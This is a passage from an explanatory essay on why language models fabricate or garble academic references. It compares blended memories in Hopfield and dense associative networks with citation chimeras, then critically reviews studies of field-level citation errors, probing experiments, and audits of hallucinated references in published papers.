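In the experiments above, one answer displaces another. In a simpler kind of network, several stored items can also combine into something new. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is a model of memory with *N* units, each in state +1 or −1. It stores a pattern of these values in the strengths of the connections between units. Given a damaged version of the pattern, it can often restore the original.

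Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the standard equations. If ξ_i^μ is the value of unit *i* in pattern *μ*, the connection between units *i* and *j* is

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

The network updates one unit at a time. Each unit takes the sign of its *local field*, h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j, where s_j is the current state of unit *j*. The *overlap* between the network's state and pattern *μ* is

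m^μ = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if half of the units agree. Substituting the connections into the local field gives, for a large network,

h_i ≈ Σ_μ ξ_i^μ m^μ

so each pattern influences a unit in proportion to how closely the whole state matches that pattern.

Suppose the network has stored a few random patterns, and each unit takes the majority value of three of them. The table lists the cases for units where pattern 1 has the value +1. The cases for −1 are the same with all signs reversed.

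| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Majority vote | Local field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3/2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the majority agrees with pattern 1 in three of them. The overlap is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and by symmetry it is the same for patterns 2 and 3. Overlaps with any other stored patterns are close to zero, so the local field is half the sum of the three values. It always has the same sign as the majority vote, so no unit changes. The blend is therefore a stable state that nobody stored, which is called a *spurious state*.

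An even blend of two patterns lacks this stability because the local field is zero wherever the patterns disagree. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* shows that equal mixtures can be stable in this way only if they contain an odd number of patterns.

One can also compare the states by their energy, a quantity that the updates never increase:

E = −(N/2) Σ_μ (m^μ)²

A stored pattern has energy −N/2. The three-pattern blend has energy −(N/2) × 3 × (1/2)² = −3N/8, which is higher. If each state is a point on a landscape with energy as its height, the blend lies in a shallower valley than the stored patterns do.

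*Spin-glass models of neural networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) analyzes very large networks that store a fixed number of patterns and update with some randomness, set by a temperature. (A chatbot's temperature setting is different and affects only how the software draws tokens.) Stored patterns are stable below a critical temperature, but blends are stable only below about 0.46 times that temperature. A moderate amount of randomness can therefore eliminate the blends and leave the stored patterns intact. Blends can also form without overloading the network, since a fixed number of patterns takes up a negligible part of a very large network's capacity.

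Blends can greatly outnumber memories. By the formula in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), ten stored patterns have 2³ × 120 = 960 three-pattern mixtures, including those that use reversed patterns.

Whether the network restores a stored pattern depends on more than how closely its starting state resembles that pattern. Dehghani stored 18 patterns in a simulated network of 400 units and started it in a state with an overlap of 0.44 with one of them, and the network recovered that pattern exactly. The three-pattern blend has a slightly higher overlap with each of its patterns, but the network can't move towards any one of them because the other two prevent it.

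A Hopfield network that stores more than about 0.138 random patterns per neuron can no longer retrieve them reliably. It still settles into stable states, but these no longer identify a stored pattern, and some have almost no overlap with any. The same update rule can therefore produce a nearly correct memory, a blend or a state with no clear source. Some blends lean towards certain patterns more than others, but *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) describes these unequal blends as specific mixtures rather than arbitrary ones. So even if misremembering and fabrication come from a single process, their results need not form a smooth continuum.

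Some related networks have no stable blends. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) describes networks whose units are vectors with several components. In simulations that started near a three-pattern blend, the network at first moved towards the blend but always ended at one of the three stored patterns.

### Emergent memories

Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, found blends in a more recent type of network. Dense associative memories can store far more patterns than Hopfield networks, because the influence of each pattern falls off more sharply as the state moves away from it. In a widely studied version, the influence falls exponentially. Hoover and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that reaches zero:

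E(x) = −(1/β) log( ε + Σ_μ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − ξ^μ‖²) )

Here *x* is the network's state, *ε* is a small constant, and *β* sets the range of each pattern. A pattern has no influence beyond a distance of √(2/β). Where the ranges of several patterns overlap, the sum can peak at the average of those patterns, which gives the energy a new local minimum.

For example, suppose the stored patterns are the points 0 and 1 on a line, and each has a range of 0.8. At 0, only the first pattern contributes, so the sum is 1. At the midpoint, both contribute, and the sum is 2 × (1 − 0.5²/0.8²), or about 1.22. The network has minima at 0, 1/2 and 1, and the one at 1/2 is the deepest. With a range of 0.6, the sum at the midpoint is only 0.61, so the blend is still stable but shallower than the stored patterns. With a range below 0.5, the two ranges no longer overlap and the blend disappears.

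Hoover and colleagues call such blends *emergent memories* when the network can still retrieve the stored patterns exactly. They stored compressed versions of 40 small images in a network. It could retrieve all 40, and it also produced new images that looked plausible but often blurry. In other simulations, some settings produced orders of magnitude more emergent memories than stored patterns.

They distinguish emergent memories from classical spurious states, which they say begin to appear when a network exceeds its capacity. This overstates the difference, since Amit and colleagues found stable blends well below capacity.

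Hoover and colleagues also compare emergent memories with hallucinations. People are especially likely to call a false answer a hallucination when the model can give the correct fact in another setting. Likewise, a network can retain every stored fact and still settle on a plausible combination of several. Hoover and colleagues call the similarity philosophical, and say that making it precise means imagining a model with an explicit energy function and a known set of stored facts.

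### What would carry the result over to transformers

A transformer has no such energy function or list of facts. Dehghani explains that the energy of a Hopfield network depends on symmetric connections, meaning that unit *i* affects unit *j* exactly as *j* affects *i*. Without this symmetry, a network generally has no energy function to guarantee that it settles. A transformer's weights are not symmetric, and it produces one token after another instead of repeatedly correcting a complete state.

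Dense associative memories are mathematically linked to transformers, but the link doesn't support the comparison. In the exponential version, the stable states are weighted averages of the stored patterns, with weights calculated much as in transformer attention. Hoover and colleagues prove that this version has no emergent memories. It can form a blend only by merging stored patterns, which can then no longer be retrieved separately. Besides, attention averages representations of the current text, not of facts from training.

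The blends also differ from chimeras. A majority vote treats every bit separately, so if 100 bits represented the name of a journal, the vote would mix three names instead of choosing one. But a chimera usually contains a complete journal name and complete author names. The analogy therefore needs a mechanism that recovers each name intact but not the original combination of names. Token-by-token generation may do this, because the first tokens of a familiar name strongly predict the rest of it, while the link between the name and a particular title is weaker.

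To test for something like emergent memories, researchers could train a transformer on artificial records, much as Zhang and colleagues used random tokens, so that they know everything in its training data. They would then look for a false combination that appears in response to many different prompts, even though the model can reproduce each contributing record correctly. The errors reported in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* meet part of this standard, since many recur in new contexts. But the paper's tracing method identifies words in the prompt, not the stored facts that contributed to the error.

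Removing records would be more informative. Hoover and colleagues identify the patterns behind an emergent memory by checking which ones it needs to remain stable. Researchers could test a chimera the same way by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different record each time. If removing any one of three records made the chimera disappear, it would be a blend of all three. If only one record had this effect, the chimera would be a distorted version of that record, and so a case of misremembering. If no single record made a difference, the model probably assembled the reference from general patterns in the data, and there would be no target record to find.

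## Which parts of a false reference are right, and whether they fail together

Retraining a large model many times, leaving out one record each time, would take a great deal of compute. The errors within a reference provide evidence that takes less compute to gather. The fields should mostly be right or wrong together if the model recalls a record as a unit, but errors in one field should be largely unrelated to errors in the others if it chooses each field separately.

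### Accuracy field by field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and no access to search. Each prompt requested 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, which gave about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. The models had to return the title, authors, venue, year and DOI as separate fields.

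A program then looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It started from the DOI if the reference had one, and otherwise searched for the title and chose the best of ten candidates. When the reference and the record didn't fully match, an OpenAI model with web search checked the reference again and could change the verdict. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

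The table gives the percentage of references with each field right for four of the models. The last model is Qwen2.5 trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | References requested | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | "Total" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
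| Qwen3-30B base | 5 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 15 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 15.4 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 15 | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

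Authors were the least accurate field in all nine models, however many references the prompt requested. DOI accuracy varied widely between models. Of the remaining fields, venues were usually the least accurate, while titles and years were about equally accurate. Chen and colleagues state that this order held in every case, but the model in the last row of the table got more venues right than titles.

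Almost every accuracy figure fell as the prompts requested more references. Within a list, the first two references were clearly more accurate than the rest, and the error rate stayed roughly level from the third onwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use their most reliable memories first. Citation style made almost no difference, but this was a weak test because the models returned separate fields instead of formatted references.

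The low score for authors may partly reflect the length of author lists. Chen and colleagues don't state what counted as a match in each field. If a single wrong or missing co-author made the whole list wrong, a model that got each name right 80% of the time would get only 33% of five-author lists right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three commercial models in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Accuracy for authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6% when they required every surname to match instead of only the first author's. A third of the lists that failed the stricter test were simply incomplete, and another 27% differed only in how names were formatted.

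In lists of 15 references, Qwen2.5-32B got the title right in 40.2% of references and the authors right in only 13.1%. At least 27% therefore had the right title but the wrong authors, whatever rule was used to score authors. The title identifies the real paper in each of these cases. If the scoring was strict, many of these references could still have some correct authors, like the MuSR reference, which kept three of the five real ones.

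### Error signals that don't transfer

Chen and colleagues also tested whether errors in different fields share an internal signal. They gave references back to Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the nine models, with markers around each field, and recorded its internal state at every token. For each field, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state to estimate whether the field is wrong. They trained the probes on 80% of the topics and tested them on the rest.

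Within a field, the probes worked well, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. But when Chen and colleagues applied a probe to a different field, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. A probe that detected false titles, for example, was almost useless for detecting false venues. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

Differences between the tokens might be enough to explain this result. Titles consist of ordinary words, years contain only digits, and DOIs mix digits, letters and punctuation. A probe could learn that certain surnames usually appear in correct references because they belong to people who wrote famous papers. This cue would help it judge author names but not years.

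The results by layer give this explanation some support. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUC of 0.83, and got worse in later layers. At layer 2, the state still mostly reflects the token itself and nearby text. The probe for authors, however, improved from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, which suggests that the later layers add information about whether the names are right. Some of the probes' success might also come from repetition. Chen and colleagues kept each topic entirely in the training set or the test set, but a famous paper can appear under several topics, so it could be in both sets.

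Researchers could test the explanation by reading the signal for every field from the same kind of token, such as the marker that closes each field. They could also train a probe on the tokens of the author names to predict whether the title is wrong. Without such a control, the probes' failure to transfer doesn't show that the errors have separate causes. The separation also varies between models, since the probes transferred noticeably better when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral Small.

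### Changing individual neurons

Probes show only that a signal is present, so Chen and colleagues also intervened in the model. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had looked for neurons associated with hallucinations in general. Chen and colleagues instead looked for neurons whose contribution to a layer's output predicted errors in one field. They repeated the selection on 20 random half-samples of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them, which left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.77 million.

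They then had the model write new references while they switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. Each row of the table gives one field's accuracy when the researchers changed that field's neurons.

| Field | Neurons | No change | Switched off | Random neurons off | Multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
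| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by about six percentage points for titles and authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. Switching off a tiny fraction of all neurons, chosen at random, lowered title accuracy by 16 points. So a small disturbance can change the results by more than the improvements Chen and colleagues found.

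Amplification had larger effects, but most of them were not specific to one field. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four also reduced accuracy for authors to zero and for DOIs to 2.4%. Amplifying the author neurons reduced accuracy more for venues than for authors. The exception was the DOI neurons, which made DOIs less accurate and every other field more accurate when amplified. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so some of the damage might have occurred whichever neurons they amplified. These interventions are weak evidence that each field has its own mechanism for errors.

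### How often every field is right

A calculation from the accuracy figures tests more directly whether fields fail together. If the five fields failed independently, the proportion of completely correct references from Qwen2.5-32B, in lists of 15, would be

0.131 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.386 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0044

or about 0.4%. But the "Total" column gives 8.0%, which is 18 times as high. For the other eight models, the reported figure is between about 30 and 600 times the product.

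Chen and colleagues don't define "Total", but in all their results it is lower than the accuracy of any single field, as expected if it counts only references with all five fields right. If it ignored the DOI, independence would predict 0.8%, or 3.4% if it ignored the authors instead. Both are still well below 8.0%.

The DOI column is harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-32B scored 53.5% on DOIs and 40.2% on titles, and it would be strange for a model to get an arbitrary string right more often than a title. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), Moses Boudourides gave a model the titles and years of 50 publications. The model left the DOI empty for 38 and got the other 12 wrong.

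Chen and colleagues' figure may be so high because the column counts every DOI that exists, whether or not it belongs to the cited paper. When a reference has a DOI, the program compares the reference with the record at that DOI. A working DOI would always match the one in the record, even if it led to an unrelated paper, as the arXiv number in the EFL reference did.

This would also make the other fields fail together. If a model attached another paper's DOI to a real title with its real authors, the program would compare the title and authors with the wrong paper and mark both wrong, unless the second check corrected the mistake. A reference that matches no record would also fail on every field. Such failures reflect the scoring as well as the model's memory.

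One can estimate how much of the excess these failures could explain. At most 46.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's references can have failed on every field, because the other 53.5% had a DOI that counted as right. Suppose that 46.5% did fail completely and that errors were independent among the rest. The overall proportion with every field right would then be

0.535 × (0.131/0.535) × (0.402/0.535) × (0.406/0.535) × (0.386/0.535) ≈ 0.054

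This is 5.4%, which is much closer to the reported 8.0% than the original 0.4% was. Most of the clustering could therefore come from whether a reference matches any record, with the fields failing independently among references that do.

The fame of the cited papers could produce the same pattern. Suppose a tenth of the references cite very famous papers, and the model gets each of the five fields in those references right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all five right in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of those references. These alone would be 7.7% of all references, which is almost the reported figure for completely correct ones.

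In this example, a paper that appears often in the training data has stronger associations between all its parts, and the model doesn't need to store or retrieve any record as a unit. The calculation shows that fields don't fail independently across all references, but it can't show whether the model recalls whole records. To find out, researchers could look only at references to papers with similar citation counts. If the fields still failed together, fame would be a less likely explanation.

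The calculation shows that errors in different fields often occur in the same reference, even though a probe for one field can't detect errors in another. The probes' separate signals therefore don't imply that the fields fail independently.

### When the user already knows the paper

Rao and Callison-Burch gave models a paper's title and first author, so the target record was clear from the start. They asked for the paper's entry in BibTeX, a format that stores the fields of a reference. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, produced entries for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing.

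Authors were now among the most accurate fields, at 91.1%, but the main test required only the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. Across all nine fields, including the volume, issue and page numbers, accuracy was 83.6%, and 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. If errors were independent, about 18% would be completely correct, or about 30% ignoring volume and issue numbers, which many conference papers don't have. So errors cluster in these entries too.

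Familiarity probably explains part of the clustering. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Every field was less accurate for the recent papers than for the highly cited ones. This gap may mean that the models relied on memory for many details even though they used search for 97.4% of the entries, but recent papers are also harder to find online.

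Rao and Callison-Burch also describe a 2025 study by Junichiro Niimi, who had GPT-4.1 generate 100 references. The model recalled papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, while most references to papers with fewer than about 100 citations were false. A paper's fame is therefore a plausible common cause of the correct fields in a reference to it.

Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields. Another 463 had at least three wrong fields, but fewer than three of those fields came from a different paper. Only 14 entries took three or more fields from another paper, an error Rao and Callison-Burch call *wholesale substitution*.

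In one case, GPT-5 was supposed to find a conference abstract about cancer recurrence after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. It substituted another real paper on the same disease, from the same year and by the same first author. The volume and page numbers fitted the substitute's journal. The reference was wrong but not a chimera, because its parts belonged together.

Gemini made a more typical error in its entry for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks". It gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556, but everything else was right. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had memorized the paper's length but not its position in the proceedings. The wrong range ends just before the paper begins, so it could also have come from the preceding paper.

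Rao and Callison-Burch also found that when the author field was wrong, the title was wrong 71% of the time and the venue 77% of the time. When the title was wrong, the author field was wrong only 33% of the time, partly because many title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

They attribute the strongest of these links to wholesale substitution. But there were only 14 substitutions, too few to account for a pattern among the roughly 250 entries (about 9%) with an author error. Missing information probably explains more of it. The models left out 10.1% of all fields and took only 1.0% from a different source. In 23 cases the models produced no readable entry, so every field counted as wrong.

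These results fit the calculation for Qwen2.5-32B. When the prompt identifies the paper, most faulty entries have only one or two errors. The comparison is imperfect because these models could search, and Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't determine whether a model had copied a field from a web page or recalled it.

### Whose names appear in false references

The wrong author names are often real, and they are not a random sample of researchers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the online archives arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, looking for titles that matched no known work. They attributed only the later increase in unmatched references to language models, since some references failed to match even before such models. They estimate that about 147,000 hallucinated references appeared in these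 archives in 2025.

Because this method can't identify which references came from a language model, Zhao and colleagues gave each unmatched reference a probability of being hallucinated, based on when the citing paper appeared. They then compared the authors credited in these references with those of real references from the same month and field. This part of the study covered only arXiv.

Authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match the profile of a real researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in real references. The proportion with male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

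Some of these matches could be accidental. If a model invents an author with a common name, the name may match a real profile. Profiles for common names can also combine several people, who then look like one unusually productive researcher. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work, but a common name can still match someone in the right field.

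The preference for prominent researchers fits the experiments on familiarity and interference, which suggest that famous names have stronger associations. Zhao and colleagues found the same preference among the real references in papers that also contained hallucinated ones. So the same associations may influence which real papers a model suggests and which names it attaches to invented ones.

In many fields, the last author of a paper is usually more senior than the first. This pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in hallucinated references, which also listed fewer authors. A model may therefore produce names that fit the subject without reproducing how real teams are organized. An author list can itself be chimeric, combining real people who never wrote a paper together.

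Zhao and colleagues counted only references with nonexistent titles, so their figures leave out real titles with false authors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined references from computing education papers published since 2021 and confirmed by hand that 30 were hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen matched no real publication, and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors.

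One of the 17 references gives the correct venue and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credits the paper to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. All three are prominent in computing education, but none of them wrote it. Another pairs a real title about online training for teachers with four false authors and an impossible page range. One reference that matched no publication credits an invented study of programming mistakes to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in the field and a co-author of *Testing Our Foundations*.

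All 17 of Denny and colleagues' cases have false authors, which they note is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that authors are the weakest field. But this agreement is largely a result of how Denny and colleagues searched. When a title matched a real paper in their database, they investigated the reference only if its authors looked wrong, so they would have missed a reference with the right title and authors but a false venue. For the same reason, the 17 cases can't show how common real titles with false authors are compared with invented titles.

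A reference's title can identify a real paper even when every author listed is wrong. This was true of ten of the 17 references. The other seven had at least one correct author.

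## Measuring how far a false reference lies from any real one

Studies differ on whether a real title with the wrong authors counts as an invented reference. According to Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, measurement began in 2023, when Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They judged 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's to be fabricated, often with real authors and invented titles. Other early work classified inaccurate references separately. In an example from *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), ChatGPT gave the right authors, title and journal for one paper but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number.

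Two studies from 2026 use finer classes and seem to disagree. Naser describes 6.0% of the unverified references in a large sample as outright fabrications. Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 references from NeurIPS papers and put 66% of them in a class called "total fabrication". The studies used different samples, but they also defined their classes differently, so the same reference can be put in very different classes.

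### Naser's audit

Naser asked ten models from seven developers for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The study left out each developer's largest models and those specialized in reasoning. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic and others for significant advances since 2020. Naser ran each prompt three times without web search, and the models produced 69,557 references in total.

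A program looked for each reference in three large catalogues: Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It compared the reference with candidate records and gave each comparison a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either title. Author overlap compares surnames. The venue and the DOI don't affect the score.

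Naser treats a reference as real if its best score is at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. By this rule, 41.7% of the references were hallucinated, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser divides the hallucinated references into four classes, and the last column leaves out the one he calls "probable real".

| Best score | Naser's class | Share of hallucinated references | Share without "probable real" |
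|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% | – |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | 74% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | 11% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% | 14% |

There is good reason to leave that class out. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of its references, and the model judged 71 genuine. It also judged all 75 sampled references that scored at least 80 genuine, as well as 8 of 75 that the program had classed as hallucinated. If these judgements are right and the samples are representative, about 17% of all the references were false, rather than the headline figure of 41.7%. However, no person checked the judgements.

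Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers rather than inventing new ones. Near misses remain the largest class after the correction, but the share of fabrications more than doubles.

The overall rate has another problem. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for influential work. Both figures are above the overall rate, so other prompts must have produced some of the references. Perhaps some prompts had the models choose five papers from a supplied list, and Naser extracted references from those responses too. Copied references would usually be real, so they would lower the overall rate. They would also make a model that gave few references from memory look more accurate, and the two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as the others.

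Naser also ran 3,030 prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic without references. The responses contained no references, and Naser infers that asking for references causes the fabrication. But these prompts told the models not to cite any papers, so the result mainly shows that the models followed that instruction.

### What the score rewards

The table applies Naser's formula to several kinds of reference. Some entries are ranges because Naser doesn't specify exactly how the program treats hyphens or partly correct author lists.

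| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right authors and year, unrelated title | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Distant chimera |
| Right title and year, entirely wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Real |
| DeepFM with another paper's authors and year | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Near miss |
| The false MuSR reference | 60 | 10–15 | 0 or 20 | 70–95 | Probable real or real |
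| A correct MuSR reference without the subtitle | 6 | 20 | 20 | 46 | Distant chimera |
| The EFL reference, compared with *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* | 4–8 | 2–4 | 20 | 26–32 | Fabrication or distant chimera |

Because authors contribute only 20 points, a reference with a real title and the right year counts as real whoever its supposed authors are. The score therefore misses one of the most common types of chimera. It can also penalize harmless differences. For example, leaving out the MuSR paper's subtitle lowers the score by 54 points.

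The DeepFM reference scores 60 against the paper that supplied its title and 40 against the paper that supplied its authors and year. The program keeps only the higher score, so the reference looks like a distorted version of the DeepFM paper, and the result doesn't record the other source.

A false reference assembled from more papers scores even lower. For example, a false reference might have a nine-word title that takes three words from each of three real nine-word titles, with its authors taken from a fourth paper and its year from a fifth. If it has nothing else in common with these papers, it scores 60 × 3/15 = 12 against each paper that supplied title words and 20 against each of the other two. These scores are low enough to count it as a fabrication, even though every part of it comes from a real record.

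An invented reference can also score higher than it should, because the program searches millions of records for the best match. Almost any plausible year matches many papers, which is worth 20 points. A score of 30 then requires a title similarity of only 1/6, which two ten-word titles exceed if they share three words. One of GPTZero's references credits John Smith and Jane Doe with "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", from 2021. Any nine-word title from that year containing "deep", "learning", "for" and "in" would give it a score of 37. Ansari uses this reference as an example of total fabrication, but it would probably count as a distant chimera under Naser's score.

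The effect is stronger when the reference names a prolific author. The search will often find something the author published in the cited year, so a reference that lists nobody else starts with a score of 40. Three shared words in a ten-word title then make it a near miss. Hallucinated references in Naser's sample listed only 1.81 authors on average, and Zhao and colleagues found that such references disproportionately name researchers with many publications. Some near misses are therefore likely to be invented papers by real authors, so the 74% can't be used to estimate how often models misremember.

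Distant chimeras made up 37% of the hallucinated references from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. Naser suggests that the two GPT-5 models hallucinate through a different mechanism from the others.

Better models might have a higher proportion of severe errors partly because they make fewer mild ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because distant chimeras made up about 4% of all references from GPT-5-mini and 7% of those from GPT-5-nano, compared with less than 2% for a typical model in the sample. The GPT-5 models might combine parts of different papers more often, or shorten real titles more often, as in the MuSR example. These two models produced only about 370 distant chimeras, so researchers could read them all to find out.

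### Ansari's categories

Over three days, Ansari read the 100 references along with GPTZero's notes and gave each reference a main and a secondary category, but didn't calculate a score.

| Main category | Definition | References |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | A mixture of real and false parts | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 |
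| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished text such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 |

Only one person coded the references, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. Ansari also reports that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure, but this follows from the procedure, which gave every reference a secondary category.

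GPTZero's selection probably raised the share of total fabrications, because the company listed only references that looked machine-made, and a small error could easily be a human mistake. Naser's sample included everything the models produced. The NeurIPS authors may also have corrected some references before publication, and nobody knows which models they used.

Ansari defines a total fabrication as a reference whose authors, title, venue and identifiers are all false, but the examples don't meet this definition. One attributes a paper by John Smith and Jane Doe to *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, a real journal, and two others name real conferences. Ansari also calls the "Mineclip" reference a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier, although it probably distorts a real preprint by Mehdi Azabou and others. The category seems to contain references whose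 title and author list match no real paper, including some chimeras and at least one probable distortion of a real paper.

Partial attribute corruption covers an equally wide range of scores. It includes the MuSR reference, which scores between 70 and 95 on Naser's scale, and a reference with nine real authors who published together in 2020 under a different title. If the two titles have little in common, the second reference scores only slightly above 40.

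The gap between 6% and 66% therefore reflects differences in both samples and definitions. Running Naser's program on GPTZero's list would help show how much each contributes.

### Counting by title alone

The largest audits use a simpler rule. In a research letter in The Lancet in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers took 97.1 million references from 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and compared each reference's cited details with the record at its identifier. They filtered out harmless mismatches and searched for the remaining titles.

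Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The increase fits the spread of language models, but they note that paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, could also have contributed.

The audit had a precision of 91%, meaning about nine in ten flagged references were fabricated. But, as noted in Practical Neurology, the researchers didn't estimate how many fabricated references they had missed, and they excluded references without a PubMed identifier. Invented references may often lack one.

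A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers or PubMed Central, rather than the citing authors, may have attached many of the identifiers by imprecise automatic matching. If so, some references got another paper's identifier only after a model had written them.

The same team later applied the title rule to 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), they found 1,135 fabricated references in 619 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% of them.

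A title search exposes the invented Claudia Goldin paper but misses the errors in the DeepFM and MuSR references, because their titles are real. The Lancet audit classifies a real title with another paper's identifier as a reference error, not a fabrication. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that partly wrong references are a bigger and more important problem than wholly invented ones.

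A test of language models by the same team suggests how much the rule leaves out. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Any real paper could count as correct, even if it did not support the passage. The table breaks down the 24,518 responses.

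| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Title not found | 55.4% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to that paper | 12.0% |
| Real title and identifier, but a wrong author list, journal or year | 16.0% |
| Correct in every field checked | 14.9% |
| Declined to answer | 1.7% |

The title rule gives a fabrication rate of 55.4%. If every field had to be right, 83.4% of the responses would count as false. The difference consists of responses with real titles but wrong or missing details. One model, for example, gave the title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. In most of the responses with a working identifier and a wrong field, the model named the right first author and invented the co-authors. Naser's score would usually count these responses as real too, since a correct title and year are enough.

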